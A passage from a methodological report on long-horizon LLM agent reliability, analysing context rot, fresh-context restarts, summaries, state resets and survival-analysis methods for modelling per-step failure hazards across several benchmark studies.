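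*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) instead used tool calls, having a model work through MD5, an algorithm that turns data into a short fingerprint, in 196 calls that each depended on the previous ones. The model's success means that its error rate per call was very low, since a model that gets 99.65% of its calls right would complete a chain of 196 about half the time. This is consistent with the compounding formula, although the paper presents the result as evidence against pessimism about compounding and long contexts.

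### Longer tasks built from solvable parts

Running sums and hidden chains have identical steps, but they don't resemble the work people give to agents. Another approach starts with realistic tasks that an agent can already do and makes them longer.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* by Wang and colleagues introduces HORIZON, a benchmark of this kind that extends tasks in four areas: websites, operating systems, databases and robot arms. Depth extension inserts necessary steps into one task, such as checking permissions before changing a file. Breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in more than 3,100 runs. Success fell in all four areas as tasks were extended, dropping sharply past a certain point. The sharp drop came very early for website tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks.

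When a task gets longer, the model, the environment and the type of work stay the same, but the difficulty of the work might change. An inserted check can introduce a new decision, and an agent with several goals has to remember which ones it has finished. Context length also increases, because longer tasks produce longer histories.

The choice of starting tasks may exaggerate the first drop. For websites and operating systems, the researchers kept only the tasks that GPT-5-mini solved perfectly in a baseline run. Some of these successes were probably lucky, so the model would fail a few of the same tasks on another attempt, even at their original length.

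The robot tasks show that success can fall sharply even when the history doesn't grow. The model wrote its whole plan before the robot arms moved any of the coloured cubes, so it never had to read a record of earlier actions. GPT-5's success still fell from 92.6% at the shortest level to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks got longer, and Claude's fell from 96.3% to 3.7%. If each level had only added another part as hard as the first, GPT-5's success at the fourth level would have been about 74% (0.926⁴). The longer tasks were therefore probably harder in themselves, perhaps because moving one cube changes what the arms have to do with the next. The percentages are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests nine tasks with three runs each.

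Wang and colleagues also had a language model label the causes of failure, and planning errors were prominent among them. A run on a joined task can fail for reasons unrelated to the task's length. In one joined web task, the agent had to find customers' opinions of a brush from Sephora and then the totals of two orders. It was already on the right shopping site, but it decided to go to Sephora first, tried to open an address that didn't work, and then repeated the same action. Its decisive mistake came at the first step, when its context was nearly empty.

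Combining unrelated questions avoids some of these problems. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) put 1 to 50 research questions into one request and had an agent answer them in a single session. It used only easy questions, each of which a standard agent had answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts. One request asked for the teams in a certain football match, the name of a fictional character and the title of a research publication. A wrong answer to one of these doesn't change the right answer to the others.

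The difficulty of each question therefore stays roughly fixed as the number of questions and the context length grow. To vary the context, Sun and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. One kept its full history, up to 1 million tokens. The other used context folding: it did part of the work in a separate branch, then kept only a short summary of that branch in its context. The advantage of folding grew with the number of questions.

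This result is consistent with context rot, because both agents faced the same questions and the one with the shorter context did better. But the agents also differed in other ways. The folding agent's training rewarded it for dividing up its work. On single questions it averaged 19.2 tool calls, compared with 10.2 for the trained full-history agent with the longest context, so it may have done better partly because it searched more. With 50 questions it opened an average of 32.6 branches, fewer than one per question, so it must have grouped some questions, answered some outside a branch or skipped some.

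Errors also compound here if a run counts as a success only when every answer is right. An agent that answers each question correctly 95% of the time would get all 50 right in about 8% of runs, compared with 36% for an agent at 98%. A small difference in accuracy per question would therefore look like a large advantage for folding. Scoring each answer separately, and recording when in the session the agent gave it, would show whether accuracy falls as the history grows.

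## Restarting an agent with an empty context

In an ordinary run, an agent's conversation and its work grow together. A coding agent at step 200 has a longer context than at step 20, and also a half-built program that contains its mistakes. A fresh-context restart separates the two by clearing the conversation and keeping the files.

Measuring the effect of a restart requires running several continuations from the same saved point with the same remaining budget, as *When to Forget* does. One branch keeps the old conversation, another receives a summary of it, and a third receives only the original task description. Because the branches start from the same point, task difficulty and any existing damage to the files are the same in all of them.

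The comparison needs a branch that keeps the old conversation. People tend to restart an agent when it has stopped making progress, but progress on long tasks is uneven, and some stalled runs would have recovered anyway. Without a continued run for comparison, those recoveries would be wrongly attributed to the restart.

Researchers can also remove the files and keep the conversation, which gives four conditions:

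| | Files kept | Files reset |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation kept | The run continues as normal | The agent rebuilds its work from the record in its context |
| Conversation removed | Fresh-context restart | The agent starts the task again |

A restart can easily lose files that the agent needs. Lyu and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs and gave them a working copy of each original to compare against. An agent's first build overwrites that copy unless the agent has saved it elsewhere. The earlier sessions had saved it outside the folder that the researchers carried over, so in four of eleven restarts the new session overwrote its only copy. The researchers repeated all four with the saved copy restored, because losing it would have made the restarts look less useful for a reason unrelated to context.

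In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the files by starting from an untouched repository and repeating every command and edit from the first part of the run, in the original order. This replay also restores installed packages and generated files, which copying one folder can miss. The agent that continued the run never saw a record of the replayed commands.

The type of budget also affects the result. If the budget limits actions, every file a restarted agent has to reread counts toward the limit. If it limits cost, a short context is an advantage in itself. At the list price Lyu and colleagues used for text the model has recently processed, $0.40 per million tokens, a call with a 200,000-token context costs 8 cents before the model writes anything, while one with a 20,000-token context costs 0.8 cents.

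### What else a restart changes

A restart shortens the context, but it also changes several other things that affect success. The table lists each one with a comparison that would isolate it.

| What changes | Likely effect on success | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The context is shorter | Raises it if there is context rot | Restart with neutral text as long as the old conversation |
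| The model no longer sees its earlier errors | Raises it if there is self-conditioning | Keep the conversation but correct the errors in it |
| The agent loses its current plan | Raises it if the plan was bad, lowers it if the plan was good | Keep the conversation and tell the agent to work on something else |
| The agent loses knowledge that isn't in the files | Lowers it | Restart with a summary |
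| The agent reads files and repeats checks | Lowers it under a tight budget | Restart with a larger budget |
| The agent makes a new series of random choices | Could go either way | Repeat the continued run as well as the restart |

A restart makes all these changes at once, so the most useful addition would be a restart padded with neutral text. If the padding cancelled the gain, length would be the likely cause. Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues included this condition in their restart experiments.

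### What the agent loses with its conversation

In the coding part of their experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix 96 software bugs from SWE-bench. They cut each run after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions and allowed the continuation as many actions as the original run had taken from that point. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| What the agent started from | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
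|---|---|---|---|
| Original files, no conversation | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Files as they were at the cut, no conversation | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Files as they were at the cut, with a summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |

Each column covers a different set of 31 to 33 bugs, so the rows don't show how success on one bug changes with the cut point. The rates without a conversation match whole numbers of bugs, such as 22 of 33 and 23 of 32, which suggests one attempt per bug. The rates with a summary are averages over summaries by twelve models, with three attempts each. The difference between a summary and no conversation is less than one bug at the 25% cut and between four and five bugs at the later cuts, so a benefit from the summary is plausible but imprecisely measured.

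At the 75% cut, most of the progress was in the files. Keeping them raised success by 56 points, compared with 18 at the 25% cut. By the latest cut, the agent had edited the code for 88% of the bugs, compared with 30% by the earliest. Many runs were also nearly finished at the 75% cut. Runs averaged about 20 rounds, so roughly five actions remained, and 41% of the successful continuations with a summary ended within two actions.

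The experiment provides almost no evidence about context rot. The researchers removed an average of 2,300 tokens of conversation at the 25% cut and 5,500 at the 75% cut. When Du and colleagues added 30,000 blank tokens, even GPT-4o, a much older model than Opus 4.8, lost at most a few points on most tasks. Removing so little text could hardly have helped, so the results mainly measure the harm from losing what the conversation contained.

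They don't measure that cost exactly, though, because no branch continued with the full conversation under the same limit. A baseline of 100% would be too high, even though Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent had solved in all three uninterrupted runs. An agent that continued from the cut with its full history would be about as likely to need more actions than the original run as to need fewer, and whenever it needed more, it would run out of actions and count as a failure. Some tasks also passed the selection partly by luck, since an agent that solves a task 80% of the time will solve it three times in a row about half the time.

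The action limit ended most of the failed runs, including 92% of the failed coding continuations with a summary. Some of those agents might have finished with a few more actions, in which case they had lost time rather than ability.

Web searches gave a different result because the web keeps no record of an agent's progress. Without its conversation, an agent cut off halfway through a search starts again with half its actions left. These agents succeeded 26.9% of the time at the 25% cut, 15.4% at 50% and 7.4% at 75%. Context length can't explain this decline, since they all started with an empty conversation. The shrinking budget probably explains most of it. Giving agents a summary raised success by 26 to 27 percentage points at every cut.

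A coding agent that has written its fix can still submit it after losing the conversation, but a search agent that has ruled out thirty candidate answers has to rule them out again unless it is told not to.

### Summaries as a middle course

A summary keeps some of this knowledge while removing most of the text. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the summary was about a tenth as long as the history it replaced.

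In one search, a shorter history seems to have helped the agent. The agent had to identify a literary critic whom an academic had called a gift to the world, and find who had published an article about the critic's influence. After 145 rounds and about 700,000 characters of history, it had tried roughly fifty critics and had no candidate. The right article had appeared in its search results in round 22, but the agent had not opened it. The original run kept its full history and needed 49 more actions to find the answer.

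The agent usually found the answer sooner when given a summary from any of eleven models. Successful continuations took between 3 and 30 actions, with a median of 14. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary identified the article the agent had overlooked, and the agent needed only three actions to check it. The other summaries didn't mention the article, so new information can't explain why those agents also finished early. They may have benefited from no longer seeing pages of failed searches.

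Chen and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a mechanism. The comparison uses only one run with the full history, and that run may have been unusually slow. Continuations were also limited to 49 actions, so none could take longer than the original and still succeed. But this limit can't explain a median as low as 14, because eleven of the twelve summaries led to success.

Summaries can also give a restarted agent false information. One summary of the same search included a false clue from a spam page, that the critic's name had seven letters. Other summaries presented guesses as facts. A language model labelled the failed continuations and found this error in 57% of those that ended early and 46% of those that used up their actions.

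Among failed runs, agents repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often when the summary had left out an important fact. Harder tasks could have caused both the omission and the repetition, but this association is still what we would expect if agents spend much of a limited budget recovering lost knowledge.

### Resetting the program state and keeping the conversation

If an agent has damaged its files, clearing the conversation leaves the damage in place. The opposite experiment keeps the conversation and resets the working environment. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on data analysis tasks, in which an agent answers a long series of requests in one persistent programming session. Tables and variables created for one answer remain in memory for later ones.

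The benchmark contains 68 tasks, averaging about 33 requests each. Later requests often depend on much earlier ones. In an analysis of the market for Netflix films, for example, at request 24 the agent must return to the scores as they stood at request 12, before it applied a penalty. Average accuracy across five models fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenth of a task. The most common error was a correct operation on a wrong earlier result, so much of this decline came from earlier mistakes carried forward.

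Once in each task, Xu and colleagues reset the programming session, which removed every table and variable but left the conversation intact. They compared accuracy on the remaining requests with accuracy on the same requests in a run without a reset. Accuracy rose slightly in tasks where the agent had got fewer than 30% of these requests right without a reset, and in tasks where it had got between 30% and 70% right. It fell substantially in tasks above 70%. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reset helps when the stored results are wrong, because the agent has to rebuild them, and does harm when they are right.

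That explanation is plausible, but chance could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose that on every task, the agent gets 80% of the later answers right in half of its runs and 20% right in the other half. Whether a task scored 20% or 80% in one run, it would average 50% in a second. The low group would appear to gain 30 points and the high group to lose 30, even if the reset had no effect. This is regression to the mean, which arises whenever researchers sort cases by one noisy result and then measure the change from that same result.

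Regression to the mean should raise the low group about as much as it lowers the high one. The low group gained little and the high group lost a lot, so the reset itself probably did some harm on average. To find out whether a reset helps after a bad start, the researchers would have to sort the tasks by their results in one run without a reset, then compare the reset run with a second run without one.

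### Fresh sessions after many hours of work

Lyu and colleagues restarted the agent after 8 to 12 hours of work, when progress had slowed. The tasks came from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a working copy of the original. Hidden tests then measure how much of the program's behaviour the agent has reproduced. The three programs were delta, which displays differences between files; lightningcss, which shrinks web style sheets; and solar, which compiles a language used on blockchains.

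Two branches started from the same code. One resumed the old session, and the other ran as a chain of fresh sessions, in which the researchers cleared the conversation every three hours but kept the files. Whenever an agent stopped, it received a message to continue. The researchers ran six of these comparisons, using GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, two generations of an OpenAI model family.

In all six comparisons, the fresh sessions gained more in the first hour. If neither branch had an advantage, this would happen by chance about 1 time in 64. The lead was small with GPT-5.6 Sol, between 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points of the hidden tests, but it was 3.5 points with GPT-6.1 Sol on delta.

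That was also the only comparison in which the fresh sessions ended clearly higher. The code passed 81.8% of the tests at the restart. By the time each run had cost $153 in total, two chains of fresh sessions had reached 91.7% and 89.3%. The original run, which kept its conversation, had by then reached 82.5%.

Codex, the product that ran the agents, automatically compacted the conversation as it grew, so the resumed session did not carry its full history. No request in the priced runs exceeded 272,000 tokens. The experiment therefore compares a compacted conversation with no conversation, and the difference in length may have been small. A fresh session could also fill much of its context within three hours.

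The agents' behavior on delta suggests a reason other than length. The notes of the resumed GPT-6.1 Sol session listed a single unfinished item, syntax highlighting, and the agent tested nothing else for an hour. Six hours later, it still passed the same tests. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, then tried a range of options, inputs and display styles, and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour. The resumed session may simply have been following too narrow a plan. Telling it to test other parts of the program would show whether a broader plan is enough without a new conversation.

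Lyu and colleagues use "context rot" to describe an agent that keeps reworking the same code for little gain as its conversation grows. This report uses the term only when length causes that pattern. Lyu and colleagues do not establish the cause. They compare a fresh session to a random restart, in which a computer search that has stopped improving begins again from a different place.

The later results with GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret. The table shows how many percentage points each chain had gained since the restart, calculated from the number of hidden tests passed.

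| Program and chain | After 3 hours | After 6 hours | After 9 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delta, chain 1 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| delta, chain 2 | +1.1 | +2.3 | +3.2 | +4.5 |
| lightningcss, chain 1 | +1.6 | +2.2 | +4.0 | +5.0 |
| lightningcss, chain 2 | +3.5 | +4.5 | +5.4 | +5.9 |
| solar, chain 1 | +0.2 | +2.3 | +2.4 | +4.7 |
| solar, chain 2 | −0.8 | +3.1 | +5.2 | +5.6 |

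A before-and-after comparison would have shown no benefit from restarting. The original runs gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points in the three hours before the restart, while the chains averaged between about 0.7 and 1.5 points per three-hour session. The remaining failures were probably harder to fix, which slows any agent regardless of its context.

The original runs slowed down even more when they continued, gaining 0.4 points on delta and 1.5 on lightningcss over about eight more hours. That was less than any chain on the same program had gained after nine hours. Lyu and colleagues nonetheless describe the final scores of fresh and resumed sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol as close, and report that two runs of the same setup can differ by 3 to 8 points. But the two chains on each program, which started from the same code, ended within two points of each other. If resumed sessions vary as little,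 the restarts may have helped more than Lyu and colleagues suggest, but one or two runs per condition are too few to tell.

The number of checks doesn't explain the gains either. On lightningcss, the original GPT-5.6 Sol session compared its program with the reference 134 times in its last three hours, but only in three areas of the program. A fresh session made 33 comparisons, and the two fresh sessions gained 1.6 and 3.5 points in their first three hours. Choosing what to test may have mattered more than testing often.

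Subagents, helpers that a main agent starts for part of a task, also begin with an empty conversation. In another branch, the researchers gave the same code to a new main agent with subagents. This team raised the score sooner than the chain did but cost more. At equal cost with GPT-5.6 Sol, the two approaches ended within 2.3 points of each other on all three programs, so a single agent starting with an empty context gained about as much as the team.

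In a separate restart on solar, a new session repaired damage that the old one had missed. The code came from a main agent working with subagents. The main agent had added two compiler checks that rejected valid programs. One rejected a string followed by a line break, which occurs in every line that imports another file. The agent then tested its changes only on stored one-line programs, which could not trigger either fault.

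Lyu and colleagues gave this code to four new sessions, two with subagents and two without. All four wrote their own multi-line test programs, ran into the line-break fault within 4 to 38 minutes and fixed it. The number of hidden tests passed rose from 910 of 1,978 to between 1,065 and 1,159, and most of the gain came from tests that the two faulty checks had broken. The researchers had no resumed session for comparison, because the original main agent had stopped working and was not sent a message to continue. The new test programs are enough to explain the repair, without any effect of context length. On delta, the researchers restarted from code that already passed 868 of 949 tests, and the two new single-agent sessions ended at 869 and 868.

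## Modelling the chance of failure at each step

A success rate doesn't distinguish a run that fails at step 5 from one that fails at step 50. But context grows from step to step, so anyone looking for context rot in run logs needs to know when each run failed. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis, provides methods for analysing this kind of data.

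### Survival and hazard

Let *h*(*t*) be the per-step hazard, the chance that a run still free of failure fails at step *t*. Survival, *S*(*t*), is the chance that a run gets through its first *t* steps without failing. It has to get through each step in turn, so

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)).

If the hazard *h* is the same at every step, the chance of surviving *n* steps is given by the compounding formula *p*ⁿ, with *p* = 1 − *h*. Context rot would make the hazard rise during a run, so survival would fall faster than *p*ⁿ. A fall in average per-step accuracy, such as the one Mittal reports, does not necessarily mean that the hazard rises.

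A researcher estimates the hazard at a step by dividing the number of runs that failed there by the number that reached it without failing. Multiplying the chances of getting through each step gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival. A run cut off by a limit counts as at risk until then and drops out of the calculation afterward. In this invented example, a time limit stops 21 of 100 runs after their second step.

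| Step | Runs at risk | Failures | Stopped by the limit afterwards | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 90 | 9 | 21 | 10% | 81% |
| 3 | 60 | 6 | 0 | 10% | 72.9% |

Simpler ways of handling the 21 stopped runs give wrong estimates of survival. Counting them as failures gives 54%, leaving them out gives 68%, and counting them as survivors gives 75%.

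The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the stopped runs would have failed at the same rate as the others. A limit on the number of steps does not violate this assumption, because it stops every run at the same step, although it leaves no data on later steps. A limit on tokens can violate it, because the runs with the longest contexts stop first. If long contexts raise the hazard, the later steps will look safer than they are.

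Agent runs also end when the agent completes its task. A completed run can no longer fail, so the hazard at step 40 applies only to tasks that take at least 40 steps.

### What happens when unlike tasks are pooled

Suppose that half of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 1% per step and the other half 10%, and that neither hazard changes during a run. At step 1, the pooled hazard is 5.5%. By step 20, 83% of the runs on easy tasks are still going but only 14% of those on hard tasks, and the pooled hazard has fallen to about 2.3%. It falls only because most of the runs on hard tasks have already failed, but this makes the agent appear to become more reliable as it works.

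The last column of the table shows what happens if every hazard grows by 2% per step, so that a 1% hazard becomes 1.02% at the second step and about 1.46% at the twentieth.

| Step | Hard tasks as a share of surviving runs, constant hazards | Pooled hazard, constant hazards | Pooled hazard, growing hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 30% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
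| 20 | 14% | 2.3% | 2.8% |

The pooled hazard halves even though the risk of failure rises in every run. A researcher who plotted the pooled hazard would see no sign of this fairly large increase.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes this effect in populations of people, animals and machines. The pooled hazard is an average of the groups' hazards, weighted by each group's share of the survivors, and over time it approaches the hazard of the sturdiest group. For example, released prisoners become less likely to reoffend over time. Individuals may reform gradually, or some may have reformed from the start while the rest never will, with a constant risk in each group.

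Mixing two groups can also produce more complicated curves. Divorce rates rise during the first years of marriage and then fall. Vaupel and Yashin show that this could happen without any "seven-year itch" if some couples never divorce and the risk for all the others keeps rising. Similarly, a pooled hazard for agents that rose and then fell could suggest that agents struggle in the middle of a task and then recover, even if no individual run followed that pattern.

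A falling pooled hazard is therefore weak evidence against context rot. A rising one would be better evidence for it if runs could end only in failure, because losing the riskiest runs can only lower the average. But runs also end when the agent completes the task, which can raise the average. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 1% hazard at every step and a length of 10 steps, and half are hard, with a 5% hazard and a length of 40 steps. The pooled hazard rises from about 2.6% at step 10 to 5% at step 11, because only hard tasks are still running.

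### A regression on individual steps

The remedy is to compare steps within the same task. A researcher can arrange the log so that each row is one step of one run, marked 1 if the run failed at that step and 0 if it did not. Each run contributes rows until it fails, finishes or reaches a limit. A logistic regression then models the hazard as

ln(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = task term + *a* × step number + *b* × context tokens + *c* × earlier errors.

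The left side is the log-odds of failure. A hazard of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. If *b* is 0.1 per 10,000 tokens, each additional 10,000 tokens multiplies the odds by e^0.1, or about 1.1. An additional 100,000 tokens multiplies them by about 2.7, which raises a 1% hazard to about 2.7%. If the data come from several agents, the model also needs a term for each agent, or one for each combination of agent and task.

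#### The task term

The task term is a separate constant for each task that accounts for whatever raises the chance of failure at every step of that task. Without it, the estimated effect of context length can include the effect of task difficulty.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* shows how misleading such a label can be. Researchers often judge a failure predictor by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random failed run a higher risk score than a random successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5. In the paper's example, an agent solved one software task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate, without looking at the run, scores 0.9 over all 20 attempts. But it scores 0.5 within each task, because all ten attempts get the same risk score.

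The same kind of predictor scored as high as 0.945 on a full set of runs. Monitors that did read the runs scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks from the early part of a run alone, though they improved later in the run. A regression without a task term could show a strong and precise effect of context length for the same reason the blind predictor scored well.

The task term works best when each task has several runs, including both successes and failures. With only a few runs per task, fitting a separate constant for each task tends to exaggerate the other coefficients. Statisticians avoid this by using a method that cancels out the constants or by assuming that they follow a common distribution.

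Even with enough runs, the task term captures only a task's general level of difficulty. If the last part of a task is the hardest, the step and context terms will absorb that extra difficulty. Runs on the same task can also differ in their risk of failure from the start, for example because one began with a better plan. The riskier runs tend to fail first, which creates the same selection effect within a single task.

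#### The step and context terms

The step term covers every effect that changes with the number of steps and isn't covered by the model's other terms, such as harder late stages, a shrinking budget and a growing list of results to track. A straight line may fit these effects badly, so researchers often give each step number its own constant.

Context rot would show up in the context term. This term should use the number of tokens in the context at the start of the step, because an error during the step may cause a long output.

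#### The term for earlier errors

This term covers both self-conditioning and lasting damage, such as a broken file. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues cite a finding that SWE-agent, a coding agent running GPT-4, eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. That comparison doesn't control for difficulty, and failed edits are probably more common on hard tasks.

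The other figure comes from *Capable but Unreliable*, which compared runs by the same model on the same task. After a tool call that departed from the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. Wang and colleagues take this as support for a causal effect. This figure is better evidence than the SWE-agent one, but errors can still cluster in a hard part of a task.

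Including earlier errors in the regression also changes the meaning of the context term. Suppose that the hazard is 2% in runs without an earlier error and 6% in runs with one, regardless of context length. By step 20, 60% of the runs with long contexts contain an error, compared with 30% of the runs with short contexts. The average hazard is then 4.4% for long contexts and 3.2% for short ones. Despite this difference, the context term is zero in a regression that includes earlier errors.

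The estimate of zero is correct if the errors came first and lengthened the contexts through error messages and repeated attempts. In that case, the 1.2-point difference is misleading. If the long contexts caused the extra errors, however, context length did raise the hazard by 1.2 points, and controlling for errors removed that effect from the estimate.

In a single run, an error at step 10 may result from the context at step 9 and also lengthen the context at step 30. The model then can't estimate the total effect of context correctly, whether it includes a term for earlier errors or leaves it out. Epidemiologists face the same problem when doctors change a treatment in response to a patient's condition. They often give each observation a weight that reflects how likely that treatment was, given the patient's history. This method could work for agents, but only if the log records everything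 that affects both context length and the risk of failure.

### Telling step number from context length

If every step adds exactly 2,000 tokens, context length is the step number multiplied by 2,000. Suppose the log-odds of failure rise by 0.02 per step. A regression with a coefficient of 0.02 per step fits the data exactly as well as one with a coefficient of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens of context, or any mixture of the two, and collecting more data of the same kind will not change this.

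*The Deterministic Horizon* treats the error rate at each step of a model's reasoning as a baseline plus an amount proportional to the number of steps so far. The paper justifies this growth by how the model's attention changes as its output gets longer, but acknowledges that the spread of attention accounts for less than half of it. Because the equation's only variable is the number of steps, it can't show whether the longer output or something else caused the rest.

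A regression can separate the effect of context length from that of step number only if runs reach the same step with contexts of different lengths. This happens in practice. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran the Gemma 4 model on data-analysis tasks with its thinking mode on and off. It averaged 18.0 turns and 37,200 tokens of context with thinking on, and 108.8 turns and 60,300 tokens with thinking off. The runs without thinking therefore had about six times as many turns but only 1.6 times as much context.

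Variation of this kind can still mislead. With thinking off, the model attempted 2,757 edits and 95.4% failed, so many of the extra turns came from the agent being stuck. Yuan and colleagues also found that a software benchmark produced the largest contexts while other benchmarks had the most extreme numbers of turns, but comparing benchmarks means comparing different tasks. The variation has to occur within a task, and failure must not cause it.

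Differences in the size of tool outputs sometimes meet this requirement. The same command may print 50 lines in one run and 5,000 in another because of a logging setting. But agents cause some long outputs by making mistakes. Researchers could instead set the maximum length of each output at random, although a low limit might cut off something the agent needs.

Compaction separates steps from tokens more sharply. An agent may have 150,000 tokens in its context at step 60 and 15,000 at step 61. The hazard should drop at that point if it depends on context length, and continue as before if it depends on the number of steps. Restarts shorten the context even more, but both methods also remove information, which could hide the benefit of a shorter context. Restarts should follow a fixed or random schedule, because restarting only stuck runs would associate short contexts with runs that were already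 in trouble.

Randomised padding gives the cleanest variation in context length. At a randomly chosen step, the harness adds a block of irrelevant text to a random half of the runs, so the extra length is unrelated to the task, the step or the errors so far. The regression's other terms can make the estimate more precise, but the comparison is valid without them. The model should not control for errors made after the padding, because those may be part of its effect.

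Selection can still bias this experiment. If padding makes the weaker runs fail sooner, the padded runs that remain will be stronger on average than the remaining unpadded runs, and the difference in hazard between the two groups will shrink. Comparing survival from the moment of padding avoids this problem because it counts every run that was in the experiment at that point.

Such an experiment needs many runs because failures at any one step are rare. Each group needs about 7,700 steps to give an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the hazard from 1% to 1.5% at the 5% significance level. If each run is capped at 40 steps and some runs end early in failure, that is roughly 250 runs per group.

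### A survival study of agents' choices

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied these methods to 84,540 runs with eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-3.1. The task imitated the marshmallow test, a well-known psychological experiment with children. At each of 20 steps, the agent could either wait or eat a marshmallow. Eating ended the run with a reward of 1, and waiting through all 20 steps earned 2.

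The event in this study, labelled a failure in the paper, is the agent's choice to claim the smaller reward. This choice is not an error like a wrong calculation or a broken file. The rules allowed it, and some agents had instructions to act as a child or to crave the marshmallow. The study is therefore useful mainly as an example of the method.

Agents claimed the reward in 17.6% of runs, and did so at the first step in 6.2% of all runs. The researchers treated runs that lasted all 20 steps as censored. They drew Kaplan–Meier curves and fitted a logistic regression with a separate constant for each step, plus terms for the model and the experimental conditions. At a given step, the odds of claiming the reward were 8.65 times as high for agents told to act as a child as for agents told to act as an adult.

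The pooled hazard falls steeply. After the first step, an average of only about 0.7% per step is enough to produce the reported total. Selection could account for much of this fall, because the agents most inclined to claim did so immediately, so those remaining at later steps were less inclined to claim. The models also differed greatly in how many claims they made. Of the 13,780 claims whose stated reasons the researchers classified, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 4,545 and GPT-4o-mini made 15.

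Bogdanov and colleagues also drew a curve for each model and found three patterns: a nearly flat hazard, an early spike, and two periods of higher risk. Differences between models can't affect these curves, but each curve still pools agents told to act as children with agents told to act as adults, so an early spike could come from the child personas alone.

The regression has no term for context length, so it can't test for context rot, even though one of the paper's figures labels a pattern "Context Fatigue". It doesn't need a term for earlier errors, because a run ends with the first claim. The step number also has an unusual meaning here, because the agent knows which step it is on and each step brings the larger reward closer, which is a reason to keep waiting.

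### What counts as failure when agents can repair errors

A claim in the marshmallow task happens at a definite step and ends the run. Failures in ordinary agent work are harder to assign to a single step, because an agent may make a mistake and continue for a while before fixing it, or never fix it.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks when several stages of failure occurred in 1,184 failed runs of command-line tasks. A language model drafted the labels, then two annotators checked each run and decided the final labels. The decisive error is the one that led to the failure. A run becomes unrecoverable at the point after which the annotators see no successful repair. The table adds the context length at each stage, assuming for illustration that the agent's context grows by 2,000 tokens per step.

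| Event | Median step | Context at that step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 | 14,000 tokens |
| Run becomes unrecoverable | About 12 | 24,000 tokens |
| First visible sign of failure | About 16 | 32,000 tokens |
| End of the run | 27 | 54,000 tokens |

If a researcher dated these failures by the end of the run instead of by the decisive error, the regression would therefore record them at contexts almost four times as long. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a repository folder at step 2, but the command failed without printing anything. It then built a website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when GPT-5 tried to save its work to the repository. The context length at step 23 could not have caused this failure, because it began at step 2.

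Dating failures by the decisive error also has a drawback, because annotators know how the run ended and count a mistake as decisive only if the agent never repaired it. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. The hazard of a decisive error therefore depends on both the chance of making an error and the chance of failing to repair it, and context length could affect either.

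Visible signs of error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But agents responded to at least one such sign before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. This suggests that the chance of repair strongly affects whether a run succeeds, although tasks with clearer error messages may also have errors that are easier to fix.

Researchers could use a run's first error of any kind as the event. This isolates context rot from self-conditioning, because no run still at risk contains an earlier error, and the regression no longer needs a term for earlier errors. However, few runs stay free of errors for long, which leaves little data on long contexts. For a fuller analysis, researchers could label every error and every repair, in both successful and failed runs, and model the chance of an error separately from the chance of a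 repair.

#### When faults enter

Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault that led to failure in each of their 95 failed runs. In the 88 question-answering runs, this fault came a median of 18% of the way through, and the wrong result appeared a median of 5.5 steps later. Humans had also labelled the decisive mistake in these 88 runs, and the language model's annotations were within one step of the human labels in 52 of them. The model placed the fault earlier than the human label in 37 runs and later in 11.

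Most of these runs were short, with a median of 9 or 10 steps in the larger of the two collections. The context was therefore probably small when a typical fault occurred, so context rot is unlikely to have caused most of the faults. It could still have kept the agents from noticing them later. In 72% of the failed runs, the agents' own record contained evidence that contradicted the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

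An early median position for the first error does not show that the hazard is highest at the start. If errors occur at a constant rate and a run of fixed length contains 3.7 of them on average, the first error falls within the first 18% of the run about half the time. Errors also make runs longer, which moves the first error to an earlier relative position. A fault at step 5 is a quarter of the way through a run of 20 steps, but only an eighth of the way through if it leads to 20 more steps of failed repairs.

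#### A model with recovery

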